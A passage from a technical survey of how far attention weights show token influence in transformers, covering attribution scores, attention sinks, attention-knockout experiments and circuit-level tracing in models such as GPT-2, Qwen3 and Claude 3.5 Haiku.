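$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(x_i^{\neg j},\, x_i\right)$$

where $x_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without $j$'s values. The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights do too. Because the comparison uses the output of the whole layer, it also includes the feed-forward sublayer, which the earlier scores leave out.

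These scores all predate 2025, and the experiments behind them mostly used BERT and similar masked models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, moved to current autoregressive models and defined a score that projects each weighted vector onto the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

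Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after multiplication by $W_O$, and $o_i$ is the output of one head or of all heads together. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of $\tilde v_j$ relative to $o_i$, and the alignment between the two vectors. A contribution weight is negative if its vector points against the output, and the contribution weights for one position add up to 1.

The scores can disagree badly. Suppose a head gives a third of its weight to each of three positions, A, B and C, whose value vectors are (6, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3). The weighted vectors are (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is their sum, (1, 1). The table gives each score for this head without the rest of the layer. The Value Zeroing and weight-times-length scores are shown as shares of their totals.

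| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective attention | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| Weight times length | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ALTI | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Contribution weight | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

B cancels half of what A supplies, but only the contribution weight and effective attention show this as a negative number. ALTI gives A a score of zero because A's vector overshoots the output and ends up no closer to it than a vector of zeros would be. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticise distance-based scores because a distance doesn't distinguish vectors that support the output from vectors that oppose it. Value Zeroing instead measures how much the output's direction would change if a position's content were missing. By that measure, A matters most and B hardly at all.

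### How the scores did in tests

Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of a text's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. A larger drop means that the model relied more on the high-scoring tokens. The table gives the average drop for BERT on two sets of film reviews and on a verb-agreement task. GlobEnc combines the length-based scores of 2021 across layers by rollout and includes the layer's second normalisation step.

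| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all multiply matrices across layers, so the large differences between them come from what the matrices contain. This is good evidence that raw attention weights are poor inputs for this multiplication. ALTI still omits the feed-forward sublayers and the classifier on top of the model, so it gives the same explanation regardless of which answer is being explained.

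*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* describes a test on single layers with 4,276 sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines the verb form. Half of the sentences were used to fine-tune the models and the other half to evaluate the scores. With the verb hidden, BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must have used the determining word somehow.

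In every layer, raw attention from the hidden verb's position gave the decisive word a lower score than random scoring did. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector improved the result considerably, and Value Zeroing did best. The length-based score did poorly when it also included the residual connection and normalisation, probably because the position's own content dominates that score.

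Raw attention probably fails in the first layer because of the large weights on special tokens, since mixing can't explain a failure there. In later layers, the test assumes that information about "pictures" is still at the position of "pictures", but an earlier layer may have copied the plural to "of" or "Martha". A score that gave those positions credit would then describe the layer correctly but do worse on the test.

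Two further tests reduce this worry somewhat. In the first, a classifier tried to read the grammatical number from the hidden verb's state in each layer. It tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave the decisive word a high score. In the original BERT, the rank correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.10 for raw attention weights, though each figure is based on only a dozen or so layers.

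The second used the scores of all layers, chained by rollout, to predict the effect of blanking out each input token. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Score chained by rollout | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight times length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation of these scores, but 0.31 is still weak. The raw-attention row is ordinary rollout, so the 0.71 correlation from Abnar and Zuidema's small model did not hold for BERT, even on a similar grammatical task.

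Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each layer, they scored each position by its average contribution to all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring positions to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. On a set of maths problems, contribution weights predicted the damage best in every model and at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Including vector length improved the predictions, but adding alignment improved them more. The scores ranked in broadly the same order on ordinary web text.

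The main test left attention sinks in place. When sinks could also be removed, raw attention ranked them as the most important positions, and the models collapsed immediately. Contribution weights avoided this but had the opposite problem in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. They ranked some of these sinks as unimportant, and removing them did early damage. A position's small contribution to the output therefore doesn't prove that the model can do without it.

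Each of the three later scores performed best in the experiments of the paper that proposed it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared contribution weights only with raw attention and two length-based scores, not with ALTI or Value Zeroing. There is strong evidence that all three scores improve on raw attention weights, but the evidence on how they rank against each other is weak.

### Attention sinks

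Attention sinks are the clearest case of tokens that receive large weights but contribute little. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives 70.8% of the attention on average but supplies 14.2% of the contribution. Mixing does not explain this gap, because the first position contains no information from other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone give the same two percentages for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

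The common explanation is that sinks let a head do nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so when a head has nothing useful to add, its weight still has to go somewhere, and a sink is a harmless place for it. Clark and colleagues had suggested this for BERT's separator token after finding that changing the weight on it hardly affected the model's predictions. The short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in 2020 fit this explanation.

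*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives it a theoretical basis. The paper proves that softmax attention must form a sink to solve tasks in which a head should act only when a certain trigger appears, while attention with ReLU, which can output exact zeros, need not. It also cites a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many positions in computer code but almost only to the first position in Wikipedia text.

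According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), it is still unclear how training makes a sink's value vector short, or how sinks arise at positions other than the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that these later sinks start in the layers where the first token's sink is weakest and last for 2 to 22 layers. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces which parts of GPT-2 create the sink but takes no position on what the sink is for.

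Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute that sinks are passive. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the sink's value vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens, which have an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other. They argue that many small weights on irrelevant tokens would add up to a drift in the direction these tokens' value vectors share if the sink did not cancel it.

Their first piece of evidence is the length of a head's output, which they approximate as

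$$\lVert o \rVert^2 \approx \alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2 \kappa^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $s$ is the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ is the length of the weighted average of the other vectors, and $\gamma$ is the inner product of the two. If sinks worked only by having short vectors, they reason, the output should be shortest when the sink gets all the weight. In practice the minimum comes earlier.

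That argument is weaker than it looks, because an early minimum only requires that the sink's vector isn't too short. For example, when $\kappa = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and the cosine is −0.2, $\gamma$ is −0.1 and the output is shortest when the sink has 76% of the weight. If the sink's vector were perpendicular to the others, and so didn't oppose them, the output would still be shortest at 80%. The measured cosine is therefore better evidence of opposition.

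The second piece of evidence is that gradually shrinking the sink's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse. The sink's content therefore matters, even though its value vector is short. But the result doesn't establish that the content matters because it suppresses other tokens. The sink might also supply a constant vector that later layers have come to depend on during training.

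Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues separated these possibilities in image models in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026). They found two kinds of sink whose attention maps look alike. Some sinks had very short value vectors, and setting these to zero changed little. Others had value vectors of normal length and passed nearly the same update to every position. Setting those vectors to zero changed the final hidden states substantially, but replacing them with the sink's vector from another image changed much less. The second kind of sink therefore supplied largely the same update for every image.

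Language models may also contain both kinds, in which case each side of the dispute is right about some heads, but this is a guess because Fesser and colleagues tested only image models. Either way, a large weight on a sink is poor evidence that the model uses the token there, though the weight can still matter by keeping other weights small. Even for sinks with near-zero vectors, blocking attention to them was much more disruptive than deleting their content, presumably because the weight then went to positions with larger vectors.

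### From positions to tokens

None of the single-layer scores solves the problem of mixing, because each one measures the contribution of a position's hidden state, not of the token that entered there. In the earlier three-token example, the layer-2 head's output at C was $0.82\mathbf{a} + 1.08\mathbf{b} + 0.10\mathbf{c}$. If the three embeddings are perpendicular and of length 1, the contribution weights are 4% for position A, 95% for position B and about 1% for position C. These weights are correct, since almost all of the output came from B's position. But projecting the token embeddings onto the output in the same way gives token A 36%, so labeling the columns with tokens is still as misleading as before, even though the weights have been corrected.

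Scoring influence between tokens requires combining the layers, so ALTI and Value Zeroing multiply their per-layer matrices, as rollout does. Their better matrices make the products more accurate, but each entry is still a single number. It measures how much of position B's state came from position A, but not which part of the state holds that contribution or whether the next layer uses that part.

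In the version of the example where each hidden state has two halves, A's true share of the layer-2 head's output at C is 5% or 77%, depending on which half the head reads. A supplies 44% of B's state as measured by vector length, and chaining the length-based scores gives 45% whichever half the head reads.

The scores also hold the attention weights fixed, so they measure only the content that a position passes on. They leave out how the first "A" affects where an induction head attends.

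## Experiments that cut a connection

Interventions can establish which route a token's influence takes, which scores calculated from a normal run of a model can't. Researchers block attention from one position to another, rerun the model and check whether its answer changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version, attention knockout. This method adds minus infinity to the chosen attention scores before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions, in all heads of several consecutive layers.

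Blanking out token A removes its influence along every route, whereas blocking attention from position C to A's position removes only the direct route in the chosen layers. Every other position can still attend to A's position.

### Three cuts and three explanations

Suppose a text contains a source token A, then an intermediate token B, and then the position C that produces the answer. The answer depends on A, and there are three simple explanations of how:

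- A reaches C directly, and B plays no part.
- B stores A's content. An earlier layer copies it to B's position, and C takes it from there.
- B steers C toward A. C takes the content from A's own position, but gives A a large weight only because of information that B absorbed from A and passed on to C's query.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern when researchers block the connections one at a time.

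| Blocked attention | A reaches C directly | B stores A's content | B only steers C toward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to A | Answer fails | Answer survives | Answer fails |
| B to A | Answer survives | Answer fails | Answer fails |
| C to B | Answer survives | Answer fails | Answer fails |

Blocking B's attention to A can distinguish direct influence from steering, which an attention map can't do because C's attention weight on A is large in both cases.

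Real models may use several routes at once. If A reaches C directly and B also stores A's content, the model may still answer correctly after any one cut and fail only when two are combined. The effect of blocking attention from C to B is also hard to interpret, because the cut removes B's own content along with anything B absorbed from A.

*Deneb-Vritra* describes a fairly clean case of direct influence. The model is an encoder that chooses between options, each with a name and a description, by computing a score at a marker token in front of each option. In the test, every name was paired with another option's description. A fine-tuned version of the model still chose by name 67% of the time. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in four middle layers reduced this to 16%. Blocking attention from the descriptions to the names in all 28 layers did not reduce it (72%), so the names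 were not influencing the markers through the descriptions. Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions in the same four middle layers raised the figure to 86%, because it removed the descriptions' competing content.

### Copying a name from the prompt

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, applied the cuts to repeating a name from the prompt, a task that looks as if it should need only the direct route. They tested the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on 100 names of well-known people, half of them one token long and half two. Each name appeared in five templates. One says that Einstein is "my friend" and asks for the friend's name. Another lists an apple, a mouse, Einstein and a flute, and asks which item is a person's name. Of the other three, one states the name outright, one says that someone wrote it in a visitor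 register, and one says that it is on a badge.

Here A is the name, C is the position that produces the answer, and B stands for the other prompt tokens after the name. He and colleagues set the chosen weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the weights on all other tokens unchanged. For the position that loses the connection, this has the same effect as Value Zeroing.

One experiment blocked attention from C to the name, and almost all of the model's answers were then wrong names or not names at all. The model could still attend to the surrounding tokens, so their hidden states generally did not contain the name in a form it could use. A search of the kind that recovers text from hidden states might still have found the name there.

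In another experiment, they left C's attention to the name in place and blocked only the surrounding tokens' attention to it. Under the direct explanation, this should have made no difference, but in almost half of the answers the model gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In the friend and list templates, it also often gave a wrong name or no name. For example, when asked which item in the list was a person's name, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel".

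In those two templates, the cut had also sharply reduced C's attention to the name in the late layers, even though that connection was still open. He and colleagues then restored C's attention to the name to its original value in each head, while still blocking the surrounding tokens' access to the name. Almost all answers again identified the right person, though not always in the exact form used in the prompt. This is strong evidence for steering, because the restoration changed only how much C attended to the name.

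Steering doesn't explain the other three templates, where C's attention to the name changed little or not at all but the model still often lost the exact form. He and colleagues conclude that copying the literal tokens and retrieving the person's identity are different computations. Another possibility is that the surrounding tokens stored part of what the model needed, such as the fact that the prompt used only a surname. Cutting the connection from C to the name can't rule this out, because it tests only whether the stored information is enough on its own.

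The layers involved fit the steering explanation. Blocking attention to the name in eight consecutive layers did little damage in the first half of the model but a lot in most of the second half. The surrounding tokens' attention to the name could help earlier. When He and colleagues restored it only in layers 5 and 6, exact copying improved substantially in both the friend and list templates. Restoring it in layers 12 and 13 or layers 19 and 20 also helped, but less consistently.

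### When a description stores the name

He and colleagues found one exception to the rule that the surrounding tokens don't store the name. They added a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", and again blocked C's attention to the name. Most answers were still wrong, but considerably more were right than without a description. Incorrect descriptions, made by swapping them between people, did not help, and "a human" helped very little. They conclude that a description can store a name if it is correct and closely associated with the person.

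The model may also have guessed. He and colleagues consider this impossible because "a physicist" fits Newton as well as Einstein, but a model that has to name some physicist could easily choose Einstein. Neither control rules this out, since "an athlete" would lead to a wrong guess and "a human" gives almost no clue. A better test would also block the description's attention to the name. The right answers should then disappear if they came from information about the name stored in the description's tokens.

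### Tasks in which intermediate positions pass content on

Earlier experiments found clearer evidence of storage. Geva and colleagues studied how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each of two models, GPT-J and a 48-layer GPT-2, they used about 1,200 statements that the model completed correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

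They also checked whether, in at least one layer, the vector that attention added at the last position pointed to the model's answer more than to any other token. The table gives the results for GPT-2.

| What the last position could not attend to | Statements with a match |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| Everything except itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% |
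| All subject tokens | 30.2% |

The last subject token was therefore the most useful part of the subject, but the earlier subject tokens also contributed directly. The last token's hidden state held more than a copy of the subject tokens, since "Apple" doesn't appear in the text. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 vocabulary items that best matched that state were related to the subject. Removing the output of early feed-forward sublayers reduced that share by about 88%, while removing attention's output reduced it by less than 30%. Most of the stored facts therefore came from the model's parameters. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the knockout with prompts in English and other languages, and in both cases locates the transfer from the subject to the last position in layers 10 to 20.

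Geva and colleagues did not block attention between the subject tokens, so their cuts don't show how information collects at the last of them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied that step in words artificially split into pieces, such as "po" and "or". They ran Llama2-7B on "err" and "or", and replaced the output of second-layer attention at "or" with the output from a run on "po" and "or". This moved the late hidden state 53% of the way towards "poor". The effect came almost entirely from the value vectors, and exchanging queries, keys or attention patterns did almost nothing. The first piece therefore affected the second through the content it supplied, not by changing the attention pattern. In words of up to six pieces, the middle pieces relayed information to the last.

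Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Label Words are Anchors* that when a prompt teaches a task by example, the label words store information from the text before them. Such a prompt might contain a film review followed by the label "Positive", another followed by "Negative", and then a review without a label. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, they blocked the label words' attention to all preceding text. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but little when done in the last five. Isolating random other words also changed little.

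This cut alone can't distinguish storage from steering, since the answers would change in either case. A second experiment can help tell them apart. Wang and colleagues replaced the examples with precomputed hidden states at the label words, so the model had no access to the text of the examples. Performance fell only slightly, as one would expect if the labels had stored what the model needed.

The label-word explanation is incomplete. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including naming capitals and capitalising words. They kept only the connections the explanation requires, which run from each example's input to its output and from the outputs and the new input to the last position. Accuracy stayed at or above 85% of the model's normal level on three tasks, but fell below 60% of it on capitals and capitalisation.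 Adding connections between examples raised accuracy above 90% of normal on all five tasks with ten examples in the prompt. An example's output position therefore also stores information from other examples, so a weight on the word "Paris" can bring in information beyond the pair France and Paris.

### What decides the route

Models that take images as well as text are useful for comparing routes, because the question usually lies between the image tokens and the answer. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. They scored how well the objects it mentioned after each cut matched those in its original description. Cuts in only the last layers still gave a score of about 0.8. Blocking the answer's attention to the image gave 0.4, so the tokens of the question, "describe the image", held a rough summary of the picture. Blocking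 the question's attention to the image gave zero, although the answer could still draw on the image directly. They also found that fine details came straight from the image tokens.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026, *Back to the Question*) added five irrelevant images to questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer from one image. In nine middle layers, blocking attention from the answer position to the irrelevant images repaired only 3% of the resulting errors, while blocking it from all text positions repaired 47%. Most of the interference had therefore reached the answer through other text tokens. In a normal run, the answer position placed more than 90% of its attention on text.

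The route probably depends partly on what the answer requires. Copying an exact name requires the original tokens, but an intermediate position can hold a summary, such as the topic of a text or the main objects in a picture. Bakalova and colleagues found a similar distinction when they replaced what the example outputs passed to the last position with the corresponding content from other valid examples of the same task. Accuracy did not fall, so the connection carried information about the task and not about particular words.

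But the type of answer can't be the only factor. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden states at the question's positions with those from a run on a different image, and checked which image the answer matched. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to recognise an object, at least 97% of answers matched the original image, so the direct route from the image dominated. For spatial relations between objects, 91% to 98% matched the other image, so the answer had been stored at the question's positions. But when the model had to say where in the picture an object was, it used the direct route for simple coloured shapes and the stored information for photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition towards the stored information.

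A second factor may be whether the information is useful for processing the intermediate token itself. A label depends on the text before it, and a model needs all the pieces of a word to represent it. "A physicist" is a likely description of Einstein, but "is my friend" could follow almost any name. Busigin and Pinter's results partly support this explanation. On a comparable measure, exchanging second-layer attention had about eight times as much effect between the pieces of a word as between ordinary neighbouring words, such as "the" and "cat". But none of these studies tested the explanation directly, and they used different models and cut connections in different ways.

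Intermediate positions can also pass on a location instead of content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to connect a colour to a shape and the shape to an item. Knockouts and trained classifiers indicated that the question token retrieved the colour's location and passed it to the answer token, which used it to find the item. The colour and shape themselves did not move between positions. This resembles steering, because the location passed on by the question token determines where the answer token attends.

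### Moving attention instead of blocking it

If a weight measures a token's influence, increasing the weight should change the output in a predictable way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which might relay information across a clause. They added a constant to these tokens' scores before the softmax in every head and layer. The largest constant raised the average weight on these tokens by 16–24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

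GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but it was tested with only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

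That conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. The paper confirms the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. It also reports the results in points of "degradation", which its methods section defines as the fall in attention with distance. If the results use that definition, the experiment compared one measure of attention with another and did not test the model's predictions.

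They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but in their results, models whose attention fell more slowly retrieved facts better. Attention fell fastest in GPT-2, more slowly in LLaMA-3.2-1B and slowest in OPT-1.3B. At a distance of 80 tokens, these models ranked the right name above three distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. These results don't support their claim, though three models are too few to establish a relationship.

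### What else a cut changes

A cut changes more than the connection it targets. In the earlier three-token example, position C gives weights of 0.05 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.05 to itself. Blocking B before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, because the weights must still add up to 1. A's direct contribution becomes ten times as large, and any change in the answer could come from that increase. Setting B's weight to zero after the softmax, as He and colleagues did, avoids this problem but leaves weights that add up to only 0.1, so the head's output vector is likely to be unusually short.

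Either way, later layers receive hidden states unlike any they received in training, which may partly explain the score of zero that Kaduri and colleagues measured. The score could mean that the model needs the question's summary of the image, or that a question without any information from the image disrupts the rest of the computation.

Bakalova and colleagues cut connections less disruptively, by replacing the keys and values with those from a prompt of the same format filled with random words. The receiving position still got ordinary vectors, but they carried no information about the real examples. Earlier work had found that zeroing the connections through the separators between inputs and outputs reduced accuracy, and had suggested that these separators carried information about the inputs. With the replacement method, the separators only needed to indicate that the prompt followed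 a template. The two studies also used different separators, which may explain part of the difference.

Other parts of the model can also compensate for a cut. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route from the image to the answer, the models used information stored in the question instead and performed about as well as before. A knockout therefore shows what a model can do without a connection, but not whether the model normally uses that connection. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about null results. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered immediately, blocking its attention to the image caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the image information was absent or unused. When the model reasoned in words first, the same cut reduced accuracy, but only if it was made before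 the model had written down the details it needed.

A connection can also look unimportant because another one outweighs it. *Deneb-Vritra* includes a version of the encoder that had learned in training to ignore misleading names, which it followed only 11% of the time. Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions raised that figure above 50%. The connection from the names still worked, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

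The choice of layers can also change the result. Geva and colleagues blocked a range of layers because information may already have moved between two positions in a layer below the cut. In He and colleagues' experiment, opening two of 36 layers restored much of the exact copying. A cut that misses a few layers can therefore make an essential connection look unnecessary. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, blocking the text's attention to irrelevant images repaired 57% of errors when it covered all 28 layers, 47% when it covered the middle nine, and only 5% to 13%, depending on the benchmark, when it covered the last ten.

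Most of these cuts cover all heads at once, but each attention weight belongs to a single head. In *Deneb-Vritra*, attention from the markers to the names predicted fairly well which groups of layers mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the weights and the effect of blocking that attention. Across the 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of removing that head was 0.01. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because removing a head also removes everything else it does, and the layer figure comes from only 13 overlapping groups. Still, a large weight in one head did not indicate that the model's preference for names depended on that head.

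## Circuits traced in detail: why a head attends where it does

Blocking a connection can show that a model depends on it, but not why a head attended to that position. To find out why, researchers trace which earlier components supplied the information in the query and the key, then change that information and check whether the attention weight changes.

### Completing a name in GPT-2 small

The best-known case dates from 2022. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, predicts the name that should follow a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the correct name, "Mary", to "John" 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this ability to 26 heads, whose main steps are these:

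1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both groups write a mark at the second "John", which indicates that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before.
2. At the last position, four "inhibition" heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy the mark.
3. The mark enters the queries of three "name movers", later heads that also act at the last position. It lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

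Wang and colleagues established these links with path patching. To test the third step, they took the inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries and replaced it with what the same heads contribute in a sentence with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to. A reader who had only their attention map could therefore tell where the answer "Mary" came from, but not that the second "John" caused the heads to choose "Mary" over the other name.

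The inhibition heads' map is more misleading. The information these heads pass on makes the model less likely to answer "John", but their largest weight is on "John", which suggests the opposite. Much of that information is about the position of the first "John", which these heads don't attend to directly.

To find out what the mark contains, Wang and colleagues replaced the inhibition heads' output with the output those heads produced on altered sentences. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" after this replacement.

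| Repeated name, according to the mark | Correct position in the mark | Reversed position in the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position made the model prefer "John" even when the mark still had the right name, but reversing only the name did not. So the inhibition heads mainly pass on a location, and this reduces the name movers' attention to that location. Reversing both made the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, although the text was unchanged.

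Two other heads attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their attention maps alone would not distinguish them from heads that support the answer.

The 26 heads don't explain everything. They retained 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all other heads with averages. But removing all the name movers from the full model reduced the preference by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's preference of 3.56, so the circuit omits something the model can use. They did not explain why the inhibition heads attend to the second "John" or what the feed-forward sublayers contribute, although the model failed without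 the feed-forward sublayers above the first layer.

Some evidence suggests that larger models use a similar mechanism. Chen and colleagues traced credit through queries, keys and values, and recovered the three main links in GPT-2 small, each through the expected route. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention of the repeated name kept its credit while the second lost it. This did not happen in control sentences without a repeated name. These results suggest that all these models detect the repetition, but do not show whether they use the same arrangement of heads to do so.

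### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Wang and colleagues had to design separate experiments for each link. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a more general method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method extends Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through features. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that tends to be active for a recognisable concept, such as "yellow".

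The earlier graphs froze the attention patterns so that the effect of one feature on another was linear. The same simplification makes the path expansion of a two-layer model exact, and in both cases it leaves out what determines where a head attends. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph had a strong connection from the token "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". But no feature in the graph could change where a head attends, so the graph could not explain why the heads attended to "Sally" and not to another word.

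The new method splits the attention score before the softmax. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, gives

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m d_m + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n g_n d_n + r_j$$

where $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and $r$ contains a constant and whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each hidden state when the other is held fixed. With $W = W_Q W_K^\top$ as before, and again leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, it therefore splits into one term for every pair of features:

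$$x_i W x_j^\top = \sum_{m,n} f_m g_n \, d_m W d_n^\top + \text{terms containing } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

Sorting these terms by size shows which feature pairs most raised or lowered the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, so researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

### Is a banana yellow?

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, the model had to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

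They traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both received strong input from features at "banana". The answers differed because different heads carried this input, the concordance heads for "yellow" and the discordance heads for "red". The input features also differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

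In the split scores, having "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed both effects. The concordance heads therefore attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour matches the fruit, and the discordance heads do so when it doesn't. The two groups also use the information from "banana" to produce different answers.

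To test this, they changed only the queries of these heads on the "yellow" prompt, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This is good causal evidence, because the intervention changed both the attention and the answer as predicted. The same heads also seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" that represents numbers five apart interacted with a feature for "5".

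A large weight from the colour to "banana" therefore counts towards "Yes" in one head and towards "No" in another. Averaging the heads' attention maps, as rollout does, could remove the difference between heads that determines the answer.

### A weight that depends on an earlier word

The two tokens at either end of the connection can explain the banana example, but the "Aunt Sally" example also involves a third position. Earlier heads had moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for names of aunts and uncles was active. Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature only in the keys of the heads that later attended to "Sally", leaving their values unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

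This is strong evidence that information from "Aunt" helped determine the weight on "Sally" in a widely used model. The experiment required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the same model where the token label does not help explain the attention. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at the position of "a".

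Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight on "a" to 0.08. The median across 51 other African countries was 0.27. This fits the head's wider tendency to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities from the named country and one foreign city, the country attended most to the foreign city.

These replacements changed the word that attends but left the Zambian information at "a" unchanged. The evidence that this information came from "chikumbuso" is based on inspecting what the earlier head writes. Blocking that head's attention to "chikumbuso" and checking whether the later weight falls would be a more direct test. The median of 0.27 suggests that part of the original 0.87 was specific to Ivory Coast.

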